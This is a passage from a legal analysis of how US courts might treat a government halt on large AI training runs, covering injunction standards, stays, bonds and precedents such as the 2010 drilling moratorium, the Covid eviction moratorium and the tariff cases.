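A lab with a strong legal argument might still be denied temporary relief. The Court in *Winter* did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, because it thought the public interest in trained sailors plainly outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs. It added that even a final victory would not justify the two restrictions, since the plaintiffs were claiming a right to an environmental study, not to an end to sonar. A lab with only a procedural claim, such as a missing comment period, could lose for the same reason.

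### The lab's losses and the government's fears

A lab would probably claim that the halt was making it lose its lead, its staff and the use of its computers. If it rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it pays $4.8 million a day, or about $91 million over a nineteen-day halt. Courts usually treat lost money as reparable because the defendant can pay damages later, but a lab generally could not recover these losses from the federal government, so it could argue that they are irreparable. The Ninth Circuit accepted that argument from the states in the citizenship case, for much smaller sums. Other judges may want proof that the loss is serious for a company of the lab's size. If the halt covers only training, the government could point out that the lab can use many of the chips to serve existing customers.

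A lab could more easily prove that it was losing its lead if the halt applied only to it while its rivals kept working. If all American developers had to stop, the lab would need evidence that foreign ones were catching up. Losing staff would also harm the lab, because researchers who join a foreign company may not return when the halt ends. But few people are likely to resign in the first two weeks, so the lab would need evidence such as job offers to its employees.

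Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how differently judges can view a lab's losses. Anthropic argued that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Judge Lin agreed in March that they would "cripple" the company. Thirteen days later, the D.C. Circuit treated the harm from the Pentagon's other designation as relatively contained. The measures before Lin were broader because they included Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

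The government's best argument is that some mistakes are irreversible. If a judge wrongly lets a developer publish a model's weights, nobody can retrieve the copies, whereas a lab wrongly halted for two months can start training again. Officials could make a similar argument about theft, because a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would keep them whatever the court later decided.

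These dangers justify keeping a halt on release more than a halt on training. A judge could let the lab train its model but forbid it to release the model before the case ends, which would prevent an irreversible release but not theft or an accident inside the lab. The judge could also add security conditions, much as the district judge in *Winter* allowed the Navy to use sonar with restrictions, four of which the Navy never challenged in the Supreme Court. A judge with no technical staff and a week to rule would find it difficult to decide which conditions were adequate.

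*Winter* also requires the lab to show that its own harm is likely, without requiring the government to show that a catastrophe is likely. The Ninth Circuit had called the Navy's predictions speculative, and Roberts replied that such predictions almost always are when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. A judge might therefore think that a 1% chance of a devastating cyberattack outweighs a near-certain loss of $91 million. But this reasoning could justify almost any halt, however weak the evidence, if the feared outcome were bad enough. To limit it, a judge would have to ask how officials had arrived at the 1%.

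### How far judges defer on national security

The Navy gave the Court sworn statements from senior officers explaining how each of the two restrictions would disrupt training. The Court faulted the lower courts for not deferring to the officers' "specific, predictive judgments", though it also wrote that military interests do not always prevail. Commerce officials are not military officers, and AI developers might know more than those officials about what a model can do. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic contained no comparable explanation, so a judge would have had little to defer to. The government would presumably have supplied reasons once someone sought an injunction, perhaps in classified statements that the other side's lawyers could not read.

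Some courts defer even without that level of detail. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended an injunction that had protected federal employees' collective bargaining. The court cited *Winter* and reasoned that the public interest favoured preserving the president's autonomy under a law that recognised his expertise in national security. The government could make a similar argument for a halt under the Export Control Reform Act.

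Judge Lin was more sceptical in March, according to *The Orwell Card* (Lee, 2026). Quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, she wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The Pentagon had said Anthropic might sabotage Claude inside military systems. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not alter or shut down the model once the government had installed it on secure networks, and the government's lawyer knew of no evidence to the contrary. The day after signing the supply-chain designation, a Pentagon official had told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

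A lab under a halt would look for similar contradictions. The June letter let Americans keep using Fable 5, which would have been hard to reconcile with a claim that the model was too dangerous for anyone, though it fit better with a fear of foreign misuse. Courts also do not always defer to the government. In the wind cases, judges released all five projects despite its warnings about radar. But radar interference is a familiar problem, and a judge may be less confident rejecting a warning about a new AI model.

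### Keeping the injunction during an appeal

If the lab won an injunction, the government would almost certainly ask for a stay pending appeal, which would put the halt back in force. Under the usual test, from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the government must make a strong showing that it will probably win the appeal and must show that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. These two factors matter most, but the court also considers harm to the other parties and the public interest.

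The burden of proof therefore shifts from the lab to the government. *Nken* requires more than a possibility of irreparable harm, so officials should have to show that serious harm is likely if this particular lab resumes work before the appeal ends. In theory, a lab defending an injunction is in a much better position than a lab seeking one.

*CASA* may have made that burden easier for the government to meet. Justice Barrett wrote that a universal injunction improperly intrudes on another branch and prevents it from enforcing its policies against nonparties, and that this harm was enough to justify a partial stay. The government did not have to prove that the injunctions would cause any practical damage. SCOTUSblog criticised the Court for deciding the issue in a couple of sentences and for not expressly considering the public interest.

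Barrett's statement about irreparable harm in *CASA* concerned injunctions that exceeded the courts' power by protecting people who had not sued. An injunction that protects only the lab would not exceed it in that way. Lawyers sometimes cite the case for the broader idea that any injunction against a federal policy causes irreparable harm. That idea goes back to 1977, when Justice William Rehnquist, acting alone, suspended an injunction against a state law. Chief Justice Roberts took it up in *Maryland v. King* in 2012, writing that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks a law its elected representatives enacted. An AI halt ordered by Commerce would not be such a law, and the lab's main argument would probably be that Congress never authorised it.

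Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of “Irreparable Harm to the Government”*, found that in 2025 the Supreme Court nearly always assumed that the government would suffer irreparable harm. The Court ruled against the Trump administration in five of 25 emergency decisions. The government's 80% success rate probably overstates its chance of reversing any particular injunction, because its lawyers choose which losses to take to the Court. By the end of March 2026 they had filed 32 applications, while one tracker listed 233 active cases against the administration. The Court also does not consider itself bound by *Nken*. In some cases it has asked whether four justices would probably agree to hear the case, whether a majority might well reverse, and whether irreparable harm is likely.

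Lower courts have not all treated the government's harm as automatic. In July 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend his ruling in an immigration case. According to the *Order Denying Stay* (2026), he was not persuaded by the government's claim that being unable to carry out immigration law was a "sovereign injury," made worse by the ruling's universal scope. But in *Alishea Kingdom v. Donald Trump* (2026), the D.C. Circuit granted the government a stay over Judge Cornelia Pillard's dissent, focusing on the government's likely success and irreparable injury. A court that concentrates on those two factors may pay little attention to how a stay would harm the lab.

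The lab would be wise to ask for a narrow injunction and detailed findings about the evidence of danger. It should also expect some delay. Judge Lin put her March injunction on hold for seven days so the government could appeal. Seven days is more than a third of the time Fable 5 was unavailable.

### The second drilling moratorium

The government might also respond to an injunction by issuing a new halt, as it did in 2010. On 20 April that year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His department published a notice to the whole industry and sent separate letters to the operators of the 33 wells then being drilled. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick 2013) describes the injunction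 and the new halt that followed.

Hornbeck ran support vessels rather than drilling for oil, and had contracts with nearly all the operators of those 33 wells. It sued on 7 June with about 40 other companies, arguing that Salazar had not justified the moratorium and had no power to impose it. The government's safety report suggested that seven outside experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to a six-month moratorium. On 22 June, a federal judge in New Orleans issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing the moratorium on any deepwater drilling.

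The same day, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Interior notified the 33 operators in writing that the moratorium temporarily had no legal effect, but did not tell the rest of the industry. Six days after the injunction, an Interior official told industry representatives that the department planned to impose a second moratorium. One executive took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. The Fifth Circuit refused to stay the injunction, but said the government could ask again if drilling was about to resume.

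On 12 July, twenty days after the injunction, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another with the same scope. He gave a fuller explanation and cited hundreds of additional documents. The Fifth Circuit then dismissed the government's appeal as moot because the blocked moratorium no longer existed. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, 137 days after the first one began.

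The district judge held the Interior Department in contempt in February 2011, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). He later approved about $530,000 in fees and costs for the companies. The Fifth Circuit reversed 2–1. Judge Leslie Southwick accepted that the department had set out to avoid the injunction's effect, but concluded that it had not disobeyed the order's terms, because the injunction barred enforcement of the May moratorium and did not mention a new one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision might encourage creative ways around court orders.

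The legal ground for the injunction made a second moratorium possible. The district judge had found that Interior probably failed to explain its decision, and an agency can try to fix that by writing a better explanation. He never decided whether Interior had the power to stop all deepwater drilling. Southwick wrote that an injunction based on lack of power would have made this "a very different case". So a lab should press the judge to rule on the government's authority, even if a procedural argument looks easier to win.

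An injunction that barred officials from using the same claimed power to stop the lab's training would cover a reissued halt and still be specific enough to obey. The lab should also be ready to amend its complaint at once if officials reissue the halt, because Hornbeck's suit did not put the second moratorium before the court.

A threat to issue another halt could have less effect on a lab than on an oil company. Restarting a rig is slow and expensive, whereas a lab can often resume a training run from a saved copy, so even twenty days without a halt could be useful. But if the Commerce Secretary had promised a second halt, a lab's directors might not approve a new run that would last several months, and cloud providers might also hesitate.

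### The injunction bond

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security, usually a bond. The security covers the defendant's costs and damages if the injunction turns out to have been wrongful. The judge can set a trivial amount, like the one dollar in *Barbara*, but may expect more from a wealthy company. In March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to ask for security that covers the government's potential losses from an injunction.

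The government might request an enormous bond to reflect the scale of a possible disaster. But the rule covers the costs and damages of the party under the injunction, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. The government's own costs from leaving one lab alone for a few months would probably be modest. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a defendant must still prove its damages to recover on a bond, and that penalties it was unable to collect do not count as damages.

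The largest labs could post almost any bond a judge was likely to set, but a university group or a start-up might have to give up its injunction if the judge asked for $50 million.

### Training under an injunction that an appeals court reverses

A lab that resumed training under an injunction would also risk punishment if the government won on appeal. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the injunction would protect it. Justices John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall debated the question in *MITE*. The company MITE wanted to take over Chicago Rivet & Machine, but an Illinois law required it to register its offer first. MITE got a preliminary injunction against the Illinois official who enforced the law, and published its offer three days later without registering. Illinois said it would seek civil and criminal penalties if the courts upheld the law. The Supreme Court struck the law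 down, so most justices did not need to decide whether the injunction would have been a defence.

Stevens thought a plaintiff who violated a law while protected by an injunction could still be penalised if the injunction was later reversed. In his view, an injunction temporarily stops officials from enforcing a law, but a judge has no power to excuse anyone from a valid law. Every litigant knows that a higher court may reverse a favourable ruling, and he saw the bond as a sign of this because the plaintiff in effect guarantees that the injunction will be upheld. He conceded that state courts might choose to treat the injunction as a defence.

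Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have presumed that the injunction permanently protected people from penalties for acts done while it was in force, unless the order provided otherwise. He argued that temporary protection is often little better than none, because few people will risk later prosecution to test a doubtful law. Courts had also accepted reasonable reliance on official statements as a defence to criminal charges. His view fits the purpose of a preliminary injunction better. If a lab could later face penalties for every day of training, the injunction would not prevent the harm that justified it.

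Stevens was writing about a federal judge's power over state law, and a federal AI halt would not raise that concern. But he also made the broader argument that federal judges have only the powers the Constitution and statutes give them, which may appeal to the justices who decided *CASA*. Criminal punishment under export law requires a wilful violation, which would be hard to prove against executives who relied on a court order. Civil penalties generally do not require wilfulness, so they are the more realistic danger.

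A lab could ask for an injunction that bars officials from ever penalising it for training done while the injunction is in force. Justice Marshall would have enforced such a clause, but Justice Stevens would have thought it beyond the judge's power. A Section 705 stay might offer firmer protection because it suspends the halt itself, leaving the lab with no order to violate, though the stay could also be reversed on appeal.

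Even Marshall thought that if MITE's takeover had succeeded under the injunction and the courts had then upheld the Illinois law, the state should be free to undo the takeover. By the same reasoning, the government might be unable to fine a lab for training a model under an injunction, but could still stop the lab from releasing or using the model once the injunction ended.

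## Whether a halt could bind some firms and not others

An injunction may let one lab resume training while the halt still binds most of its competitors. *CASA* makes this more likely, because a judge who thinks a halt is unlawful will often protect only the firms in the case. Similarly, federal courts disagreed about a ban on evictions during the Covid pandemic, so only some landlords could evict tenants. Uneven enforcement would be a bigger problem for a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe, since the labs that win in court might be the ones officials fear most.

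### Why one lab's win does not free another

The country has 94 federal district courts. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, even in the same courthouse, though judges often follow each other's reasoning. An appeals court's published ruling binds the district courts in its region, or circuit. Only the Supreme Court can settle a question for all the district courts, which is partly why Anthropic could win in San Francisco and lose in Washington.

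In suits between private parties, a defendant who loses an issue once may be bound by the result when other people sue over the same issue. But the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that a new plaintiff cannot use someone else's win to stop the federal government from arguing an issue again.

Sergio Mendoza was a Filipino doctor who served in the Philippine Commonwealth Army during the Second World War. A wartime law let foreign servicemen become American citizens if they applied by the end of 1946, but for nine months the government had no official in the Philippines with authority to naturalise them. In 1975 a judge in California ruled for 68 other Filipino veterans, most of whom had the same complaint. The government withdrew its appeal two years later, after a new administration took office. Mendoza applied in 1978, and the Ninth Circuit later held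 that the government could not relitigate the issue it had lost in the earlier case.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Rehnquist wrote that making the government's first loss final would stop the law from developing and deprive the justices of the views of several appeals courts. It would also force the government to appeal every defeat, even those it could accept. The veterans who had won in 1975 kept their victory, because the government cannot litigate the same dispute against the same people twice.

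A lab that sues after another lab's win would therefore have to argue its case from the beginning. It could cite the earlier opinion, but the judge could disagree with it. The winning lab might be able to use its win against a second halt, even after its injunction ends. In *Stauffer Chemical*, decided the same day as *Mendoza*, the Court held that the government sometimes cannot reargue an issue against the same opponent. The lab would probably need a final judgment that Commerce lacks the power to stop training, not just a preliminary injunction.

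Officials can also apply a ruling only to the party that won and keep enforcing the policy against everyone else, which lawyers call nonacquiescence. In the early 1980s the Ninth Circuit held that the Social Security Administration needed evidence of medical improvement before stopping someone's disability benefits. The agency paid the people who won in court but kept cutting off others in the same region without that evidence, until Congress changed the law in 1984. Judges object much less when an agency ignores a ruling from a different circuit.

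At the May 2025 argument in *CASA*, Solicitor General John Sauer said the government generally follows an appeals court's precedent within that court's region, but he would not promise to do so every time. Even the general practice would be hard to apply to AI. If the Ninth Circuit ruled against a halt, a lab with its headquarters in San Francisco and its data centre in Texas would say the ruling covered its training, and officials might say it did not. The lab could resolve the dispute by suing in California.

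### Eight labs under one halt

Suppose the Commerce Department publishes a rule that bans large training runs, the APA covers it, and eight developers want to train.

1. Labs 1, 2 and 3 sue in different courts. Each wins a preliminary injunction that protects only itself.
2. Labs 4 and 5 sue and lose, because their judges think the rule is probably lawful.
3. Labs 6, 7 and 8 do not sue.

Of the eight labs, only Labs 1, 2 and 3 may train. Officials who penalised Lab 6 for training would not be in contempt of any injunction. Each entry in the table changes one fact from this starting position.

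| Change | Labs that may train |
|---|---|
| The judge in Lab 1's case vacates the rule | All eight |
| Another judge certifies a class of all affected developers and protects it with an injunction | All eight, unless the class leaves out firms with their own lawsuits |
| Texas wins an injunction against enforcing the halt at data centres in Texas | Labs 1, 2 and 3 anywhere, the other five only in Texas |
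| Lab 3's injunction does not cover the cloud provider that rents it machines | Labs 1 and 2 |
| The Supreme Court suspends all three injunctions | None |

Vacatur would free even Labs 4 and 5, which had lost, just as it freed ATS Tree Services from the noncompete ban. If the Supreme Court limits vacatur to the plaintiffs, the outcome will be like that in the original case, with Lab 1 free and Labs 4 to 8 still bound.

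The class result assumes the class also includes smaller developers, since eight members would probably be too few. If the judge excluded labs with their own cases, Labs 1, 2 and 3 would still have their injunctions and Labs 6, 7 and 8 would have the class order. Only Labs 4 and 5, which had sued and lost, would be unable to train. Their lawyers would presumably appeal or ask to join the class.

Texas would struggle to win such a broad order. If it did, the benefit to a firm would depend on whether it already had machines in Texas. A lab with all its chips in Ohio could not move a large training run to Texas in a week, and renting space there could take months.

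Lab 3 could start training again if the judge extended its injunction to the cloud provider's work for it.

If the Supreme Court suspended only Lab 1's injunction, Labs 2 and 3 would keep theirs at first. But in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) the Court told lower courts that its emergency orders should inform how they handle similar cases. Within days, the government would ask for the other two injunctions to be suspended as well, and it would probably succeed unless Labs 2 and 3 had relied on different legal arguments from Lab 1's.

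### The eviction moratorium

In September 2020, to slow the spread of Covid, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords from evicting certain tenants who could not pay their rent. Landlords who broke the ban risked fines or jail. The CDC relied on a 1944 public health law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination but not evictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium* (2021) describes how courts disagreed over whether that law authorized the ban.

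| Date | Case | Court | Ruling | Landlords it protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2020 | *Chambless* | Western Louisiana | Injunction refused | None |
| 25 February 2021 | *Terkel* | Eastern Texas | Moratorium declared unconstitutional | The plaintiffs |
| 10 March 2021 | *Skyworks* | Northern Ohio | Moratorium declared beyond the CDC's power | The plaintiffs and members of a home builders' association |
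| 15 March 2021 | *Tiger Lily* | Western Tennessee | Moratorium held unenforceable | Those in western Tennessee |
| 5 May 2021 | *Alabama Association of Realtors* | Washington, D.C. | Moratorium vacated | Everyone in principle, but the judge suspended her ruling during the appeal |

Judges in Georgia and Arkansas also refused to block the moratorium. In Texas, the judge did not issue an injunction because he expected the government to respect his declaration (Holland & Knight, 2021). The government did respect it, but only for the people who had sued. Two days later, the Department of Justice (2021) announced that the ruling did not "extend beyond the particular plaintiffs" and that the moratorium remained in effect for other landlords. It took the same position after the Ohio ruling (Department of Justice, 2021).

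In *Skyworks, Ltd. v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2021), the plaintiffs asked Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio to clarify that his ruling applied nationally, or at least throughout northern Ohio. He held that the declaratory judgment bound only the parties, wherever they were, and the members of the National Association of Home Builders. The ruling therefore covered a member landlord in Oregon but not a nonmember landlord in Cleveland.

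Calabrese came close to cancelling the moratorium for everyone. He wrote that it was hard to imagine an order that deserved nationwide vacatur if this one did not. A landlord who agreed with the CDC could choose not to evict anyone, so vacatur would not have forced anything on landlords who had not sued. But he found the wording and history of the APA unclear and left the question to higher courts.

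A Tennessee ruling made the moratorium unenforceable within one judicial district, according to Law360, and the Sixth Circuit refused to suspend the ruling. The D.C. Circuit, however, thought the moratorium was probably lawful. After the Washington judge vacated it, the department did not repeat its claim that only the plaintiffs could benefit. It appealed the same day and said it would seek an emergency stay (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Issues Statement Announcing Decision to Appeal Alabama Association of Realtors*, 2021). The department evidently treated a ruling for everyone as an emergency but tolerated rulings limited to a few landlords.

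On 29 June 2021 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the vacatur suspended. Justice Kavanaugh voted with the majority, although he thought the CDC had exceeded its power, because the moratorium had only a few weeks left and he wanted time for rental assistance to reach tenants. The CDC let it expire and then, on 3 August, issued a new version for areas where Covid was spreading quickly. The Court blocked that version on 26 August, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. That was 182 days after the Texas ruling.

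The eviction moratorium could still achieve much of its purpose while some landlords were exempt, because each eviction it prevented kept a family at home. But an AI halt that stopped only five of eight labs might not prevent five-eighths of the danger.

### The tariff cases

President Trump imposed tariffs on most imports in 2025 under IEEPA, the emergency powers law. On 28 May 2025 the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases from the whole country, held them unlawful in *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* and barred the government from collecting them from anyone. Sohoni notes that the trade court thought a universal injunction was constitutionally required because import duties must be uniform throughout the United States. The Supreme Court decided *CASA* a month later. In August the Federal Circuit agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but cancelled the universal injunction and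 told the trade court to reconsider the injunction's scope.

The rulings were suspended during the appeals, so the government kept collecting the tariffs from everyone, including the companies that had sued and won. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, according to Bradley's *Court of International Trade Orders Reliquidation of IEEPA Tariff Duties* (2026). That ended the tariffs for every importer, 268 days after the trade court's first ruling.

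The next dispute was over who could get refunds. In *Atmus Filtration, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a case brought by one company, Judge Richard Eaton of the U.S. Court of International Trade ordered refunds for all importers. He reasoned that *CASA* interprets the Judiciary Act of 1789, whereas Congress set up the trade court in 1980 and gave it national reach and exclusive power over these claims. He was also the only judge hearing the refund cases, so no other judge would contradict him. On 27 March he extended the refunds to entries that customs officials had already closed for good, according to Thompson Hine (2026).

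The government appealed, arguing in its brief that universal refunds "cannot possibly be squared with CASA", as quoted in ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). Officials had certified about $100 billion in refunds by August, so the dispute was mainly over the closed entries. The government said importers with closed entries could file their own lawsuits, as hundreds of others had. Importers answered that the trade court's national jurisdiction let it order refunds for all of them, according to Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*.

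Eaton's argument about exclusive jurisdiction is his strongest, because when only one court can hear a claim, its uniform relief cannot conflict with another court's ruling. His argument about dates is weaker. A federal statute gives the trade court the same powers in equity as a district court, and *CASA* holds that those powers do not include universal injunctions. Labs could not use either argument against most halts, since any of the 94 district courts might hear a case. If Congress sent all challenges to a single court, labs could try the exclusive jurisdiction argument.

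Even after *Atmus*, importers who had not sued were worse off than those who had. After another of Eaton's orders in July, Steptoe advised them to consider filing a complaint to get their refunds as quickly as possible. Husch Blackwell (2026) described waiting for a class action as an alternative that would solve the problem of a universal order, but warned that the government could oppose certification. Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, reported in *Plaintiffs in IEEPA Tariffs Class Action Issue Statement on Certification* (2026) that the court certified a nationwide class on 8 October. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* that the plaintiffs asked a month later for automatic refunds to all eligible importers.

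The government had replaced the tariffs with a 10% surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. On 7 May 2026 a divided panel of the trade court held the surcharge unlawful but protected only three importers from it (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026). The three were Washington State, a spice company and a toy company. The other 23 states in the case lacked standing because they had not shown that they paid the duties (Kelley Drye, *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful*). The Liberty Justice Center, which represented the companies, said hundreds of thousands of importers had paid the surcharge or were still paying it.

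That ruling split an industry much as a party-only injunction would split AI developers. The government appealed and had obtained a temporary stay by 13 May, according to Semmel and Braverman (2026), so the three winners were exempt for less than a week before the surcharge applied to everyone again.

### How long a split would last

A split among the largest labs should end sooner than the one over evictions, because each lab can afford to sue. A lab would not wait long to sue while its rivals trained, and once Lab 1 had won, Labs 6, 7 and 8 could file in the same court. This might take roughly as long as it did for the wind developers, when separate judges let all five projects resume within three weeks of each other.

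Labs 4 and 5 would have more difficulty. A lab that is denied a preliminary injunction can appeal, but that usually takes months. If the government has not yet filed an answer, the lab might be able to drop its case and refile in another court, though the new judge could send the case back. Some labs might choose not to sue. Anthropic negotiated when the government restricted Fable 5, and a company with large federal contracts might do the same even while its rivals trained.

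The government could prolong the split by not appealing its losses, since a lab that won everything it asked for would have nothing to appeal. If every lab that sued won, the question might never reach the Supreme Court, and officials could go on enforcing the halt against labs that had not sued. Justice Kagan raised this problem at the argument in *CASA*, doubting that a government that kept losing narrow cases would ever ask the justices to intervene.

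The plan would work badly if any lab lost, because Labs 4 and 5 could take the question to the Supreme Court themselves. The government might then try to end their cases by offering them licences. The two labs would have little reason to refuse, even if a court might let their cases continue. Labs 6, 7 and 8 would still have no ruling they could use.

Officials who believed that large training runs could cause a catastrophe would have strong reasons to appeal at once. The government appealed the eviction ruling in Texas within two days, although the ruling affected only a handful of landlords, and it appealed the Section 122 ruling within a week. In *Mendoza*, the government withdrew its appeal after a change of administration, which is when it seems most likely to let a loss stand. A government that cared more about controlling particular companies than about safety might be content to leave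 three labs free.

If a halt bound some of the largest labs and not others, that difference would probably last weeks rather than months, unless one of them lost in court. University groups and start-ups could wait much longer for relief.

### Several courts or one answer

Supporters of party-only relief argue that several courts should consider a hard question before anyone settles it for the whole country, a process lawyers call percolation. In a 2021 case about bump stocks (devices that let a rifle fire faster), a Sixth Circuit panel said that any injunction should be limited to the four states in its circuit. As Calabrese recounts, the panel thought it absurd that the government should have to win every case to keep its rule. The full Sixth Circuit later vacated that opinion for other reasons, but many judges share the concern.

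The eviction cases benefited from percolation, in which several lower courts consider a question before the Supreme Court decides it. The Texas judge examined the limits of Congress's power over commerce, while the judges in Ohio and Tennessee examined the public health law. The D.C. Circuit gave the best argument for upholding the moratorium. The justices had all of these opinions when they ruled in August 2021. AI cases might benefit even more, because few judges know much about training a large model, and a second judge could ask for evidence that the first had not thought to request.

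The case for uniformity is that a rule is either lawful or not, and people's rights should not depend on whether they can pay for a lawsuit. Barry Appleton, a law professor quoted by ABC News, thought the government had the better legal argument on tariff refunds, but added that a refund "should not be a reward for litigating". Pedro and Steinman argue that the harm from narrow relief falls mostly on marginalised groups, whose members often lack the money to sue.

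A lab might also argue that a halt makes sense only if it applies to everyone. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument about other policies. Sohoni cites a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit refused to limit relief to some of the immigrants in a programme for people from unsafe countries, because the statute did not allow the government to protect only some people of a given nationality. But officials can easily exempt individual labs from a training ban, and although the Constitution requires import duties to be uniform, it does not require this of commercial regulation.

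Several courts can consider a halt's legality while it binds every lab or none. In the first tariff cases, every importer kept paying while appeals courts and then the Supreme Court examined the law. A Section 705 stay would do the opposite, suspending a halt for every lab while the courts disagreed. Either approach would leave somebody with the wrong result for months, but no lab would gain an advantage over the others by suing before a sympathetic judge.

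### A safety halt that stops only some labs

The protection a partial halt gives depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each of the eight labs has an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If only Labs 1, 2 and 3 train, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. On these invented numbers, stopping the other five labs would cut the risk by roughly half.

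The labs are unlikely to be equally dangerous, however. If the main risk comes from whichever developer builds the most capable model, and Lab 1 is well ahead, stopping Labs 4 to 8 might achieve almost nothing. Their customers could move to the labs that were still releasing new models, some of their researchers might follow, and cloud providers might offer the winning labs the machines that the halted labs could not use. A partial halt could therefore give the leading lab more resources than no halt would. But a lab with fewer rivals might be under less pressure to hurry and might spend longer on safety testing.

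A lab that agreed with the halt might have stopped training willingly if every other lab had stopped too. But once Lab 1 won an injunction, it would take customers from the cautious lab, whose directors might then sue even though they still thought the halt was right. Landlords who supported the eviction moratorium did not face this pressure, because a landlord does not lose tenants when a neighbour evicts someone.

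These effects would also influence the judges. The government could argue that every injunction undermines the halt, so an appeals court should suspend all the injunctions. Lab 6 could answer that officials have already had to let three labs train, so letting a fourth train adds little risk. This answer would become stronger with each new injunction. A judge who was unsure about the danger might find it decisive, and the halt could then collapse quite quickly even if no court cancelled it.

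### How a split ends

Putting all the cases before one judge would be the quickest way to prevent conflicting rulings. A district judge can transfer a lawsuit to another district where the plaintiff could have filed it. Every lab could have sued in Washington, D.C., so the government might ask to move all the cases there. A special panel of judges can also assign related cases from different districts to a single judge for all pretrial proceedings, including preliminary injunctions. But the panel often takes a couple of months, and it may see little need to act when only a few cases raise a purely legal question.

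When a statute sends challenges directly to the appeals courts, a lottery can choose one court to hear them all. Employers, unions and states challenged the federal Covid vaccination rule in several circuits in November 2021. The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule, but the lottery then sent all the cases to the Sixth Circuit, which lifted the suspension in December. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. Assigning all the cases to one judge or court gives everyone who sued the same answer, but it does not protect anyone else unless the court also grants broad relief.

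An appeals court ruling would narrow the split between firms bound by a halt and firms free of it, but wouldn't end it. If the Ninth Circuit held that Commerce had no power to stop training, any lab based in California could sue and expect to win. Labs in other circuits could still lose, and if their appeals courts disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, the Supreme Court would be much more likely to take a case.

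The Supreme Court can act quickly, as it did in the TikTok case, when it decided whether Congress could force the app's sale six weeks after the D.C. Circuit ruled in December 2024. Even after the Court held a halt unlawful, a lab that never sued could still need a court order if officials kept enforcing the halt against it, but any judge would have to follow the Court's ruling. Solicitor General Sauer said in the *CASA* argument that the government would respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments.

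The government can also give up the policy for everyone, as it did in the steel case of 1952. Calabrese points out that the injunction the Supreme Court upheld protected only some of the steel companies. President Truman could have kept the other mills while their owners went to court, but he returned all the mills immediately. A president who believed that AI training was about to cause a disaster might keep the halt in force for every firm the injunction did not protect.

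Some policies expire before the courts finish reviewing them. The Section 122 surcharge ended in July 2026, and on 2 December importers filed a proposed class action over more than $31 billion the government had collected, according to James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* An importer that never sued may still get its money back, but a lab kept under a halt while its rivals trained could not recover the lost time.
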